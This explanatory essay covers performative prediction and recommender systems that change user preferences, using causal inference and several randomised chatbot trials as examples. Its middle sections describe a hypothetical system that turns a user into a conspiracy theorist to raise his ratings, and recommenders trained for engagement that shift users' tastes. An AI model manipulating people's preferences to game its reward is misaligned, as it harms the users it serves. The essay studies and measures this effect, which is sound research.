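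Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general account of models that change what they predict. A bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and note that it can be read as the result of the intervention do(θ). The model's average loss once deployed is

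PR(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ matters twice, because it determines both the predictions and the data that will judge them.

Their simplest example has one parameter, θ. In a numerical version, half of a news app's readers are sports fans. The app predicts that a fan will click on a sports story with probability 0.5 + θ and anyone else with probability 0.5 − θ. It shows the story more prominently to readers it predicts will click, which makes them more likely to click. Fans actually click with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ, and other readers with probability 0.3 − 0.2θ.

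Suppose the app starts with θ = 0, so 70% of fans click. Retraining on that data gives θ = 0.2, and then 74% of fans click. Further rounds give 0.24, then 0.248, approaching 0.25. At θ = 0.25, the app predicts that 75% of fans will click, and 75% do. This is a stable point, meaning that retraining on the data the model produces gives the same model.

A stable model need not be the best one. The average squared error in this example is

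PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ²

which is lowest at θ = 1/3. The app then predicts 83% for fans while only 77% click, so its probabilities are wrong. Yet its error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the stable point, because it has made readers' behaviour more predictable. In general, if μ is how far fans' clicking would be above one half without any influence and ε is the strength of the influence, the stable point is μ / (1 − ε) and the optimal point is μ / (1 − 2ε).

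The two points also require different evidence. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that a developer can check stability with data from one deployed model, but finding the optimum requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review with the same title as Perdomo and colleagues' paper, compares stable points to echo chambers because the data there never contradict the model.

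At the stable point, the app's log shows 75% of fans clicking. The log would look the same if the app had no influence and 75% of fans always clicked. Running a second model would distinguish these cases, provided the app assigned readers to the models at random. If the app switched models between months instead, a change in clicks caused by the start of the World Cup might look like an effect of the new model.

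### Which preferences should count?

A system can also change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical system that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would rate being shown conspiracy theories at −100 before he is converted and +100 afterwards. If the system maximises the ratings Bob gives at each step, converting him loses 100 points once and gains 100 at every later step, so the total is positive over any period longer than two steps.

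Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences would avoid this, and it is close to what the redesigned recommender does. But if Bob already believed in conspiracies when he arrived, the system would keep showing him conspiracy content. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They also show that the same mathematics can describe influence that most people would welcome. We can't determine from data or a diagram which of Bob's preferences should count.

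How much the system changed Bob is a different kind of question, with a causal estimand:

E[preference | do(system)] − E[preference | do(baseline)]

This is a causal inference problem because nobody observes what the same users would have wanted without the system, and users who saw less of something usually differ in other ways from those who saw more. Suppose a video app can predict from people's searches who is about to take up gardening, and recommends gardening videos mainly to them. A month later, these users want more gardening videos than other people do, but they would have wanted them whatever the app recommended. The app's log would still make it look as if the recommendations had caused their interest.

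Adjusting for the searches would remove the error. But Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* that common practices, such as splitting a recommender into modules, lead companies to ignore features they have recorded, which has much the same effect as never recording them.

*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes storing, with each item shown, another item the algorithm could have shown instead and the relative probability of the two. This identifies an average effect even when unrecorded confounders influence both users' preferences and the choice of items. The estimate is of the effect of content as that algorithm delivers it. If an app's gardening videos tend to be short, the estimated effect of gardening videos includes any effect of their length.

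### Estimating shifts before deployment

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict how a recommender would shift users' preferences before deployment. Using logs of what users saw and chose, they trained a model to infer each user's preferences at every step. They then simulated how those preferences would develop under a new recommender. Their main baseline was a recommender that shows items at random, and they called preference shifts under it "natural".

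They also trained a recommender that gained credit for choices that users would have liked under their initial or natural preferences. The table compares it with two ordinary recommenders, one trained only for immediate engagement and one for long-term engagement. Higher scores are better:

| How the choices are valued | Immediate | Long-term | Long-term, with the extra credit |
|---|---|---|---|
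| By users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By their natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender was the most engaging, but its users ended up choosing things they would not have valued at the start. The recommender trained for immediate engagement moved preferences in the same direction, but less far. So a system can change users' preferences even if it isn't rewarded for planning to do so.

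The recommender in the last column was trained on the measures in the table, which makes its results less impressive than they look. A harder test used only the preferences inferred from logs. For an ordinary long-term recommender trained in the learned simulation, the estimated total of the three scores was 7.17, more than twice the true total of 3.36. The estimates were too inaccurate to measure either recommender's influence, but they correctly ranked this one below the recommender with the extra credit, which had a true total of 15.52.

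The researchers could check this only because the users were simulated. With real users, the method needs an assumption about how choices reveal preferences. It also needs logs from varied recommenders to provide overlap. The baseline is also debatable, since few people would otherwise spend their time watching random videos.

### Trials with real users

Recent studies avoid confounding by assigning people to AI systems at random, but what they measure depends on the comparison group. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults gave advice on real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything. The others read a fixed text written by AI. Those who had talked to a chatbot then gave more weight to personal goals, such as achievement, relative to social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51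 standard deviations. This difference had almost vanished by the next task. The study measures the effect of conversation compared with reading AI text, and the effect compared with using no AI could be larger or smaller.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships over five days. The chatbot was personalised for some participants but not others. Their feelings of closeness to it changed more with repeated use than with personalisation. Randomisation supports a causal interpretation only of the personalisation finding, because everyone used a chatbot. The finding about repeated use comes from comparing earlier days with later ones.

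Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report a 28-day trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned the type of topic, and asked before and after whether people would choose AI for discussing personal issues:

| Topic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
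| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The non-personal group is a baseline for the effect of topic, but not for the effect of using ChatGPT. The trial enrolled 2,539 people, and the groups differed by up to 11 points at the start, more than chance would usually produce if the groups were about equal in size. Different kinds of people may therefore have dropped out of each group. Shi and colleagues adjust for initial preferences, which helps but can't correct for everything else that influenced who stayed.

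They also found that people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer AI afterwards. They did not randomise the validation, and people who were already warming to the chatbot may have told it more about their feelings.

Two shorter experiments in the same paper show how much the baseline matters. After five minutes of conversation about an emotional experience, 70% of people assigned to an AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those assigned to a human stranger. Before the conversation, 68% of the first group and 62% of the second had chosen an AI. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from people becoming less keen on AI after talking to a stranger. Adding a third group that talked to nobody would show how much the AI itself changed people's preferences.

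Even in a well-randomised trial, a change in the user can be mistaken for a change in the system. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) analyses a field experiment with celebrity content in which the platform could learn from the behaviour the experiment produced. If people still watch more celebrity videos after such an experiment, their tastes may have changed, or the recommender may have learned about a taste they already had. A company could distinguish these explanations by offering everyone the same fixed set of videos afterwards. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit on how far a system may shift people's preferences from a baseline. When preferences are hidden, it suggests a similar measurement, which compares what people would choose in one fixed situation.
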